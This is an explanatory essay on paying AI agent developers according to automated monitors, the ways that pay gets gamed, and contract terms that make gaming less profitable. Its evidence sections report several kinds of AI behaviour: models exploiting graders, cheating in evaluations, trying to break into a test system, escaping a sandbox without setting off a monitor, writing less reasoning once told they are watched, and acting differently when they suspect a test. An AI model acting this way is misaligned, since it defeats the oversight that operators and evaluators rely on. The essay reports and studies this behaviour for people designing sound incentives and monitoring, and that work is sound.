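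The closest real evidence on this choice comes from the insurers that turned to private ratings. They faced a charge that depended on an assessment, and they could influence who made it. Those with the most to lose moved furthest towards the assessments that turned out to be lenient. This pattern is what we would expect from the example, although the insurers may have had other motives and a rating isn't software.

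The evidence from Gujarat on reporting is mixed. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year. Pollution fell less among plants that filed than among all plants, and Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the ordinary system had not filed. They point out that the regulator encouraged these plants not to file by saving its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants.

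Yet honest auditors did not clearly deter plants from filing. The reform made filing much riskier for a dirty plant, but 70% of plants in the reformed group filed in the first year, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, 70% of the reformed group filed, compared with 64% of the others. Chance could explain either difference. In principle, a plant that failed to file could lose its water and electricity, which may have kept some plants filing, although others avoided the duty by claiming it didn't apply to them.

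An operator that uses several developers could look for the same kind of underreporting. If the developers whose agents draw the most complaints from shoppers also report the fewest incidents, the operator has more reason to look into the missing reports than the ones it received.

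## How far evidence from public contracts applies to AI developers

There seems to be no published study of how AI developers behave when a monitor sets their income. The prediction that they will game it rests on an argument from older contracts:

1. Developers respond to money much as contractors did.
2. Monitors measure conduct imperfectly.
3. Developers can raise the measured result without improving the conduct.
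4. So AI contracts will produce gaming like that in public contracts.

There is good evidence that automated scoring is imperfect and that both developers and their models can exploit its flaws. The evidence that developers respond to money as contractors did is weaker, though it would be surprising if they didn't. Even if all this holds, the record from public contracts is a poor guide to how much gaming to expect and of what kind. American training centres could choose when to record a trainee's exit, whereas an AI agent's log records the time of every message. But an AI developer can train 20 versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which training centres could not do with their caseworkers.

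### Developers and public rankings

The closest evidence on how developers respond to scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score, and a high score is good publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none.

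To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain from trying more versions, with about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another.

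So developers choose between models by a score that matters to them, at least when the rules allow it. That doesn't show they would respond to a $2 fee. A public ranking can affect a developer's whole business, whereas the fines from one shoe shop may be too small to justify an afternoon of an engineer's time. The fines become a serious incentive if many operators rely on the same monitor.

In one respect, developers might respond to payment incentives more strongly than contractors did. Some American caseworkers had other motives, and some British advisers didn't know what a success would pay. A developer that chooses or trains its model by the monitor's score applies the incentive to every conversation. Its engineers may object to what they see, but they see only a tiny share of those conversations.

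### Flawed scoring rules

Researchers often test AI agents by giving them tasks and having a program score the results. These programs work much like payment monitors, except that no payment depends on the score. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) used an automated tool, BenchJack, to look for ways to pass 10 such tests without doing the work. In nine of them, the tool found an exploit that worked on at least 90% of the tasks, usually because of a flaw in the scoring's overall design. These results show what a program can achieve when it searches for flaws, which most models don't do when they are just given a task.

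How often models exploit such flaws unprompted varies widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two of Anthropic's Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, fourteen models tried to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2,912 attempts, or 1.3%. Only eight of the 38 earned any credit, and none of those that tampered with the grading program raised a score. The models had long runs and many chances, so this is some of the best evidence against expecting gaming everywhere.

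The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a less reassuring result in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks much depends on how each developer trains its models. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI counted the attempts with an automated monitor and treats the totals as minimums.

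In one case AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test system. An agent working for a shop will also get requests it can't fulfil, and an agent trained to earn the fee can earn it on those requests only by misleading the monitor.

Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), the estimate ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24, depending on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. If a developer and an operator each had money that depended on that estimate, both would have a strong preference about how to count the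 cheating.

### Loopholes in rules written for people

The tests above use scoring programs, but contracts and regulations also contain loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built a set of 72 simulated rule systems called SocioHack to see whether models would find them. They based 32 of the systems on real rules that institutions had later amended to close known loopholes. For each one:

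1. They took out the amendments and gave a language model the original rules, together with the way the simulation would score outcomes.
2. The model wrote a strategy, and a second language model worked out what would happen and scored the result.
3. Reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, adjusted the model towards strategies with higher scores.
4. When a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it and ran the process again.

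The model was never told to look for loopholes, but its strategies matched 61% of the historical amendments. In one simulation, a traveller earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. The model proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city, with a connection at the real destination, and skipping the last flight. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, since the airline would send a checked bag on to the final stop. This strategy alone exploited loopholes that nine of the ten real amendments address.

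The effect of the training was modest. Given as many attempts, the same model found 54% of the loopholes without further training. On the rule systems Liu and colleagues invented, training did no better than the best of the other search methods. The historical loopholes are also public knowledge, so some may have appeared in the model's original training data. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models can find loopholes than that rewards cause them to do so. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

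In a test relevant to fines, Liu and colleagues made the penalties in the rules up to 20 times as large. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them in the end, which makes sense if a good loophole avoids the penalized act. When they asked the model to review its own exploits, it identified only 37% of them, so an operator would be unwise to use a developer's model to monitor its own work.

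### The least-flagged of 20 models

A developer can benefit from a monitor's blind spots without knowing what they are. Suppose the developer has 20 candidate models for the shoe shop's agent. The average candidate breaks a rule 20 times in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 15 of these violations and misses 5. Misses vary between candidates because some break rules in ways the monitor is worse at detecting. Violations and misses each have a standard deviation of 2 per 1,000 tasks across candidates, and the two are unrelated. The developer runs the monitor on every candidate, over enough tasks that luck hardly matters, and releases the one with the fewest flags.

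Because flags are violations minus misses, their standard deviation is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83

If the flag counts follow a bell curve, the lowest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation is 2.83, so the chosen model has about 1.87 × 2.83 ≈ 5.3 fewer flags than the average candidate. Violations and misses contribute equally to the variation in flags, so only half of that difference, about 2.6, is a reduction in violations. The other half comes from violations that the monitor misses.

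| Per 1,000 tasks | Average candidate | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 15 | 9.7 |
| Violations | 20 | 17.4 |
| Violations missed | 5 | 7.6 |
| Share of violations missed | 25% | 44% |

Flags fall by 35% and violations by 13%. With a fine of $10 per flag, the developer saves about $53 per 1,000 tasks, but the drop in violations is worth about $26 if each violation does $10 of harm. In the model of care and gaming, the developer had to spend money to hide violations. Here it has done nothing that anyone would call cheating, and the agent has improved a little.

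Repeating the test doesn't reveal the problem. If the shop runs the same monitor on the chosen model with new tasks, it will again get about 9.7 flags, because the model still behaves the same way and the monitor still misses the same things. By contrast, the lucky copy's advantage in Chatbot Arena would tend to disappear as more people voted. A low flag rate that persists month after month shows only that the result isn't luck, but a manager may take it as proof that the improvement is real.

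The shop needs a different check. The chosen model commits 17.4 violations per 1,000 tasks, and a second monitor that misses 5 of them on average, but whose misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, would flag about 12.4. People could also read a random sample of logs. If the whole gain in flags had been real, the model would commit 14.7 violations per 1,000 tasks. Because violations are rare, reviewers would need to read roughly 9,000 logs to tell that rate from 17.4 with reasonable confidence, at a cost of about $60,000.

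The result depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the measured gain is 7.1 and the real gain is 3.5. If the candidates differ less in how often they break rules (a standard deviation of 1) and more in what the monitor misses (a standard deviation of 3), choosing the best of 20 gives a measured gain of 5.9 but a real gain of only 0.6. This could easily happen when a developer has already fixed the obvious faults in all of its candidates.

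Training a model directly on the monitor's score may widen the gap further, because training against a checker can preserve an exploit while making it look more compliant. Liu and colleagues found this when they kept adding rules.

All this requires the developer to run the monitor, or something close to it, before release. That is easy for a company like Zendesk, which sells both the agent and the monitor. A developer that saw only a monthly bill would need many months to compare 20 models.

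### Complete logs and repeatable tests

Some features of AI agents make gaming easier to catch than it was in public contracts. An operator with full logs can see what the agent did in each case, which the researchers who looked for evidence of parking in Dutch contracts could not do. Altered dates are also unlikely to mislead an operator that keeps its own copy of the log.

Tests are also easier to repeat with AI agents. A payer can't send the same jobseeker through two training centres, but the shoe shop could send the same 1,000 opening messages to last month's agent and this month's agent in an afternoon. If the agent started giving shorter answers to hard questions just after the developer's pay changed, the comparison would show it.

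OpenAI uses a method of this kind, called Deployment Simulation, to test new models on recent real conversations. It reports that the method improved its estimates of how often several models would misbehave and made the models less likely to recognise a test. OpenAI also points out that outside evaluators usually can't do this, because users' conversations are private. A shop is better placed because it has its own customers' messages. But once the new agent answers differently from the old one, the shopper's next recorded message may no longer make sense, so the first reply is the easiest to compare.

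Software can also recheck far more old records than any inspectorate could. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. People would have needed about 80 million hours to read all 481 million at ten minutes each. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. However, an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a whole set of relevant ones, including the record of the fourth incident. A recheck can't find incidents in logs that were never collected for it, and an operator often has to rely on the developer to collect them.

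Logs may also become less informative as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while the best earlier model could do this for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

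AISI also tested whether models could escape a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards, and the environment was the weakest of those simulated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide. A refund that never reached the shopper is hard to hide from a monitor that can see the payment records, but bad advice about a product may not be.

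### Speed, scale and identical copies

Each American training centre could apply its tricks only to its own trainees, whereas a developer can sell copies of one agent to hundreds of shops. Suppose 500 shops each have 10,000 conversations a month, and an update leads the agent to close 2% of them with a reply that satisfies the monitor but not the shopper. That would produce 100,000 wrongly counted resolutions in the first month, worth $200,000 at $2 each. The total would be the same whether or not anyone at the developer intended it.

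AI developers can also get feedback much faster than the training centres, which learned once a year whether they had won an award. A developer with access to the monitor can change the agent, score thousands of conversations and change it again on the same day. If the parties renegotiate the contract only once a year, the developer may have tried hundreds of versions before the operator can change any of the terms.

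Identical copies also benefit operators, because a fault found in one shop probably exists in the others. Reviewers who read 200 logs drawn from all the shops would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the bad replies. A single shop that reads 20 of its own logs has only a 33% chance, and it may dismiss the one it finds as a fluke. But these chances hold only if a reviewer can recognise the bad reply. If the transcript looks fine and the shopper just gave up, reading more transcripts won't help much, and the shop has to ask its customers.

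### Models that suspect a test

Operators may want to use tests to choose an agent or decide how many violations a contract should allow, but the results could mislead them if the agent behaves differently in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents evidence from its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技.

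Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it or acting on it. But such a test provides hardly any information about how the model behaves when the thought doesn't arise. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it considers that it may be under evaluation and in 5% when it doesn't:

- in the test: 96% × 1% + 4% × 5% ≈ 1.2%
- in live work, if it considers the possibility in only 10% of tasks: 10% × 1% + 90% × 5% = 4.6%

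The real rate is about four times the measured one. If the 5% were 0.2%, the test would measure a rate of about 1%, while the rate in live work would be about 0.3%, so the test would overstate the problem. The operator couldn't easily tell which case applied, because only about 40 of every 1,000 test runs would show the agent's behaviour without the thought.

Research hasn't settled whether models more often behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. This suggests that tests make models look better than they are. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen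 (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that models may also behave badly in tests because they detect that nothing they do in a simulation has real consequences.

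The effect of test awareness on the newest models is also in dispute. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in AISI's tests because of improved training or because they recognized the test. An operator therefore can't multiply a test result by a standard factor to get the corresponding rate in live work.

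A payment monitor reads live work, so its flag rate doesn't depend on a staged test. But an agent may still behave differently if it has information about the monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that in OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning after being told they were being monitored. If the shoe shop's monitor relies on its agent's written reasoning, the flag rate could fall in the first month just because the agent's instructions mention the monitor.

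## Contract terms that make gaming less profitable

An operator that can't fully trust its monitor can still write the contract so that gaming the monitor earns less. The most detailed proposal of this kind is an insurance scheme from Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*. The scheme would charge the operator, which may also have developed the agent, a toll on each risky action before the agent takes it.

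### A toll on each risky action

The operator starts with a budget for tolls. When its agent proposes an action with outside consequences, such as a payment or a deletion, software takes these steps:

1. It looks up the action's "safe default", a less risky step towards the same aim. For a large refund, this is a draft that a person must approve.
2. It estimates the risk of loss from the action and from the safe default. The toll is the difference, or zero if the action is no riskier.
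3. If a cautious estimate of the toll fits within the remaining budget, the agent goes ahead and the software deducts that amount. Otherwise the software blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person.

The risk estimate gives rare, large losses more weight than their average. In Chen's main version, the risk of a loss *Y* is

(1/*γ*) × ln E[exp(*γY*)]

where E is the average and a higher *γ* means more caution. Suppose a refund has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and a draft has none. The average loss is $10, but with *γ* at 0.005 the toll is about $181.

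*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tested the scheme with three models that proposed changes to a real database. A low budget prevented losses from all three, but it also stops agents from doing much of their work. The budget needed to release half of the agents' authority to act varied 22-fold across four test environments, so an insurer couldn't use the same budget for every job.

### Five ways to avoid the toll

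*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) lists five ways an operator could try to pay less without taking less risk, and a contract term to counter each.

| Form of gaming | What the operator does | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Breaks a large refund into small ones within an account | The toll depends on the account's running total |
| Late choice of safe default | Picks a risky default after seeing the toll, so that the difference looks small | The contract fixes the default in advance |
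| Rerouting | Spreads refunds over several accounts, sessions or related companies | The insurer adds up everything under common control |
| Failed calls | Uses an agent whose requests the software often can't read | The operator pays a fee for each failure |
| Misdeclaration | Declares a reliable model and deploys a riskier one | The insurer checks, and charges a penalty if it finds a mismatch |

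In Chen's refund example, the toll on an account is half the amount by which its total refunds exceed $100. A single $1,000 refund costs $450. If the operator splits it into ten $100 refunds on the same account, the toll is still $450, because the first refund is free and the other nine cost $50 each.

The operator could instead open ten accounts and refund $100 from each. Every account stays within its allowance, so the operator pays no toll if the insurer treats them separately. Chen's remedy is to add the accounts together and charge half of the total, which is $500. (Adding them up accounts for $450 of this. The other $50 arises because the combined rule has no $100 allowance.)

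This works only if the insurer can tell that the accounts have the same owner, which Chen assumes the operator can't hide. Because the combined toll depends only on the total, a shop that gives ten different shoppers an honest refund of $100 each would pay the same $500 as one disguising a single large refund.

### Why a failed call shouldn't count as safe

An agent acts by sending a tool call, a request in a format that other software can read. If the format is wrong, the insurer's software can't price the action and nothing happens. If the insurer records this as a safe outcome and charges nothing, an unreliable agent becomes a way to avoid tolls.

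Suppose a successful call is worth *V* to the operator and costs an average toll of *μ*, while a failed call costs it *C* in delays and lost work. If a share *f* of calls fail, the operator's average gain per call is

(1 − *f*) × (*V* − *μ*) − *f* × *C*

More failures increase this gain whenever *μ* is larger than *V* + *C*. Chen used the *μ* from test runs, about $7,130, and tried 48 combinations of *V* and *C*. The free-failure rule favoured the unreliable model in 45 of them.

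When *V* is $1,350 and *C* is $500, the operator loses about $5,782 per call with a reliable agent but only $500 with one whose calls all fail. A fee above about $5,282 per failure would make the reliable agent the less costly choice. An insurer that doesn't know *V* or *C* could set the fee equal to the average toll, which is always enough as long as *V* + *C* isn't negative.

The unreliable model, Kimi-K2.5, produced unreadable requests in all six pilot runs but failed only about 36% of the time in a larger test. At that rate, the operator would lose about $3,900 per call, so the operator would still prefer the unreliable model.

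However, both agents lose money in this example, and a sensible operator would buy neither the agent nor the insurance. The $7,130 is a cautious reserve, roughly five times the average loss of about $1,350 from a destructive action. If the toll equaled that average loss, failing wouldn't be profitable, because $1,350 is less than *V* + *C*. The 45 out of 48 result therefore partly reflects how high the tolls were, and lowering them might work as well as adding a fee.

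The fee also applies to honest mistakes. An operator whose agent gets the format wrong in 2% of calls would pay an average of about $106 per call.

A request can also be readable but ambiguous. In Chen's example, a request might mean either a $400 refund, which carries a $200 reserve, or an email that commits the company to a $400 invoice, which carries a $400 reserve. The insurer reserves the higher amount, so the operator gains nothing by being vague.

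### The penalty for declaring the wrong model

Chen's contract charges more for less reliable models. Suppose the toll on refunds is 50% with a reliable model and 70% with a less reliable one. On $1,000 of refunds, an operator that deploys the less reliable model but declares the other pays $500 instead of $700, a gain of $200. If the insurer detects this with probability *q* and charges a penalty *κ*, misdeclaring stops paying when

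*q* × *κ* ≥ gain, so *κ* ≥ gain ÷ *q*

If a lie gains $200 and has a 30% chance of detection, the smallest sufficient penalty is $200 ÷ 0.3, or about $667. This is Becker's expected penalty calculation. If several lies are possible, the insurer has to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to detection probability, which may not be the most profitable. A lie that gains $50 and has a 2% chance of detection requires a penalty of $2,500.

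If the insurer can never detect the lie, *q* is zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large *κ* is and can't outweigh the $200. The insurer then has to find a better test, stop offering the cheaper rate, or accept that some operators will lie.

The chance of detecting a substituted AI model ranges from zero to near certainty. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested an audit that sends 200 prompts to a service and measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the hardest setting, where the cheaper model was an older version of the advertised one, the audit never detected the substitution.

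With short answers from a different provider, the audit detected the same older version 33% of the time using 200 prompts and 62% using 400. The larger audit would reduce the penalty needed to offset a $200 gain from about $606 to $323. The 200-prompt audit cost less than 16 cents in fees to the service, but the auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model, so this method can't be used on models whose developers keep them private.

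Some operators may declare the right model but run it at lower numerical precision to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of services that declared different precision for the same model. With eight answers, its test scored between 0.67 and 1.00, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The services came from different providers, so precision may not explain all the difference.

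Chen also assumes that the insurer never accuses an honest operator. In simulated audits, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged one honest service 6.9% of the time. If *a* is the chance of a false accusation, the penalty must be at least gain ÷ (*q* − *a*). With *q* at 30% and *a* at 5%, the minimum penalty rises from $667 to $800, and an honest operator pays an average of $40 in undeserved penalties.

### What Chen's proof assumes

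Chen proves that, with all these terms in place, an operator never does better by using any of the five forms of gaming than by being honest. The proof requires that:

- the insurer can trace all accounts under common control;
- every profitable misdeclaration has some chance of detection;
- the operator keeps the same model throughout, or declares any change;
- before any premium, the operator is at least as well off with the contract as without it, and the tolls cover the insurer's expected costs.

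The failed-call example doesn't meet the last condition if the operator can simply decline, since even the reliable agent loses $5,782 per call.

Chen identifies a sixth form of gaming that the contract doesn't prevent. The insurer has to calibrate its risk estimates on examples, and an operator could lower its later tolls by supplying harmless ones. Chen suggests that the insurer draw a separate sample for calibration. An operator could also try 20 agents and keep the one whose risky actions the software prices too low. None of the five terms addresses this, and the agent would pass every check on its identity and format.

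### Inspecting only when it is worthwhile

A more accurate monitor would help with most of these problems, but it costs more to run. Under an *adaptive contract*, the buyer starts with a cheap check and pays for a closer inspection only if the check gives certain results. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a buyer who can't see which model the developer is using.

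They tested it on answers to 805 prompts from three OpenAI models. The free check was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. In the inspection, which cost 30 cents, a person compared the answer with one from a reference model. They assumed that an answer was worth $2 to the buyer if it won this comparison and nothing otherwise. The best contract was:

- for a long answer, pay 3 cents without inspecting;
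- for a short answer, inspect it and pay 47 cents if it wins.

Under this contract, the developer profits most by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspection costs the buyer an average of 3.3 cents per answer. The buyer gains $1.00 per answer after all costs, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. When Saig and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was better about 90% of the time, usually by 1.5% to 21%.

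The developer in this test can only choose between models, but Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a real one could also adjust the length of its answers. Their figures suggest that it would want to shorten them. With GPT-4o, it earns about 4.6 cents per answer after computing costs. If it trained the cheaper GPT-4o mini to answer everything briefly, and these answers won 39% of the time, as that model's short answers already do, it would earn about 18 cents. The buyer would have to pay for an inspection every time, and its gain would fall from $1.00 to about 30 cents. Very brief answers to difficult questions would probably win less often, but the developer would still earn more than with GPT-4o if more than about 10% of its brief answers won.

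A cheap check that the developer can't easily influence would be safer. In a second study, Saig and colleagues used software tests on 500 bug reports, starting with two tests and having the option to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the extra tests if the code had passed both initial ones. When tests were more expensive, it called for them if the code had failed both, and at still higher prices it never did. Saig and colleagues argue that incorrect code rarely passes such tests, although BenchJack's exploits show that scoring programs for agents can have serious flaws.

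An operator might also inspect jobs at random. Suppose it inspects one job in ten and pays $20 for each inspected job that passes. If it instead inspected one in 1,000 and paid $2,000, a developer whose jobs all pass would have the same expected income, but the operator would spend 99% less on inspection. The operator could always save more by making payments larger and rarer, so the theory has no best contract, though no real developer would accept the extreme versions.

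Saig and colleagues avoid this by adding a rule that an inspection can only reduce the payment. In one of their examples, random inspection then lowers the operator's total cost by about 3%, from 6.6 to 6.375.

### Weaker incentives

The simplest way to make gaming less profitable is to make less money depend on the monitor's output. In the worked example of care and gaming, with separate costs and the original monitor, reducing the fine from $6 to $3 cuts the developer's spending on gaming from $162 to $40.50. Violations rise from 76 to 88, but the two companies' combined net gain rises from $6 to $61.50. The case for a smaller fine is weaker if the monitor is hard to game.

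Simpler incentives can also help when the operator doesn't know everything the developer could do. Dütting and colleagues describe a job that turns out to be worth $0, $1 or $7. The best contract for the payer pays $3 for the $7 result and nothing otherwise, leaving the payer $3.50 on average. Paying the hired party half of the value instead leaves the payer only $3. But if the hired party finds a cheaper method that the payer hadn't thought of, the first contract might leave the payer as little as 67 cents, while the half share would leave at least $1.

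This protection depends on basing the developer's share on the real value of the work. If the shoe shop instead pays the developer half of the value a monitor reports, the developer can still earn more by inflating the report.

### Delayed payment

Waiting before paying gives the operator time to learn about failures that the first verdict missed. In the earlier example of a difficult parcel complaint, the developer expected to earn 30 cents from a proper attempt and 75 cents from a short answer that led 40% of shoppers to give up. Suppose the shop holds each $2 for 30 days and cancels it if the shopper gets in touch again about the same problem. If 5% of the shoppers the agent helped do so, and 70% of those who gave up, the expected profits become:

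- proper attempt: 60% × 95% × $2 − $0.90 = $0.24
- short answer: 40% × 30% × $2 − $0.05 = $0.19

The proper attempt now pays the developer more, but only because so many neglected shoppers came back. If fewer than about 64% had come back, the developer would still prefer the short answer.

While a payment is held back, the developer can't use the money. At 10% annual interest, holding $2 for 60 days costs the developer only about 3 cents, but a new company may struggle to pay for two months of computing power before it earns anything. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, 2014) describes the best date for a bonus as one that balances the information gained by waiting against the recipient's impatience.

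Developers can still aim for results that last only until the payment date, as the American training centres did when they stopped contacting people after the third month. Delaying payment also doesn't prevent case selection, since easy cases usually still look like successes a month later. To address case selection, the shop would need to adjust prices for difficulty.

Regulators should be more careful than operators about imposing payment delays. After the 2008 financial crisis, British rules made banks defer bonuses for three to seven years. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) modelled such rules in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. In their model, moderate delays reliably reduce risk-taking only when employees have lucrative alternatives, and very long delays always increase it.

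When a rule covers only part of a pay contract, shareholders who want risk can change the parts it doesn't cover, such as salaries and the size of bonuses. A shop that wants honest results has no motive to do this. But if a regulator required delayed payment and both companies preferred a lenient monitor, they could adjust the price in the same way.

### Clawback

With a clawback, the shop pays the developer at once and can reclaim the money if it later finds that a verdict was wrong. But the shop may have trouble collecting if the developer disputes the finding or has gone out of business.

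Recovering only the payments found to be false barely discourages gaming. If the shop reviews 2% of resolutions, a false one worth $2 costs the developer an average of 4 cents. The shop could instead apply the sample's error rate to the whole bill. If it reviewed 200 of 10,000 paid resolutions and found 10 false, it would reclaim 5% of the $20,000 bill, or $1,000. The developer would then expect to lose the full $2 for each false resolution.

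At ten minutes each, the 200 reviews cost about $1,333, which is more than the shop recovers, so the sample is worthwhile only if it also deters gaming. The estimate is also rough, since a sample of that size is consistent with overpayments from about $400 to $1,600. The companies would have to agree on who draws the sample and ensure that the developer doesn't pay the reviewers or know in advance which conversations they will read.

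Research on executives suggests that clawbacks push some gaming into other forms. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied companies that voluntarily adopted clauses for recovering pay based on misstated accounts. Such clauses reduce misstatements, but the paper found that some of the companies began to manage profits by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending. It reports that this improved short-term profits and share performance, but that the trend reversed after three years.

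An AI developer might respond similarly if the shop reclaims money only when a log or verdict is false. The developer would have less reason to manipulate the record but just as much reason to avoid or neglect difficult conversations.

### Human appeals

Appeals let the developer contest false flags, but they do little to reduce gaming, because the developer won't appeal a verdict that is wrong in its favour. If the shop can appeal too, it can challenge a "resolved" verdict when a shopper complains, but it won't hear from shoppers who gave up.

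The cost of an appeal also matters. In the earlier example, contesting a $2 fine cost the developer $7. If the shop refunded the $7 after every successful appeal, the developer would gain about 60 cents on average by checking each flag, because about 85% of the flags are false.

The shop would then lose nearly $14 on each false flag, including its reviewer's time, instead of keeping $2. This gives the shop a good reason to fix the monitor. But it also gives the shop a reason to choose a monitor that rarely flags anything, or to reject valid appeals, so someone else should decide the appeals.

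### Liability for actual harm

If the developer pays for harm instead of flags, fooling the monitor doesn't reduce what it owes. Suppose the worked example has no fine, but the developer must pay for the $10 of harm from a violation whenever someone proves it, which happens 40% of the time. Each violation then costs the developer $4 on average. With separate costs, the developer spends $32 on care and nothing on gaming the monitor, and violations fall to 84. The net gain is $128, compared with about $62 under the best fine with the original monitor.

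That figure excludes the cost of proving harm, which would far exceed $10 in most courts. Liability is therefore a poor remedy for thousands of small failures, such as bad answers about shoe sizes. It suits rare, serious harm better, because a victim who has lost $50,000 has reason to gather evidence, including evidence that no monitor collected.

Developers can still reduce what they owe by making harm hard to prove. They might keep fewer logs, or settle early in exchange for the customer's silence. A contract can require them to preserve logs and presume they are at fault if the logs are missing.

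Liability is also weak against a developer that can't pay the full damages. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a $100,000 safeguard would prevent it. The expected harm is $500,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer with only $1 million to lose has an expected loss of $10,000, so it won't buy the safeguard.

Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make bank shareholders put up more of their own money than regulate bonuses, because owners with more to lose will themselves discourage excessive risk. An operator could similarly require a developer to post a bond or buy insurance, though a premium based on a monitor's verdicts would bring back the incentive to game the monitor.
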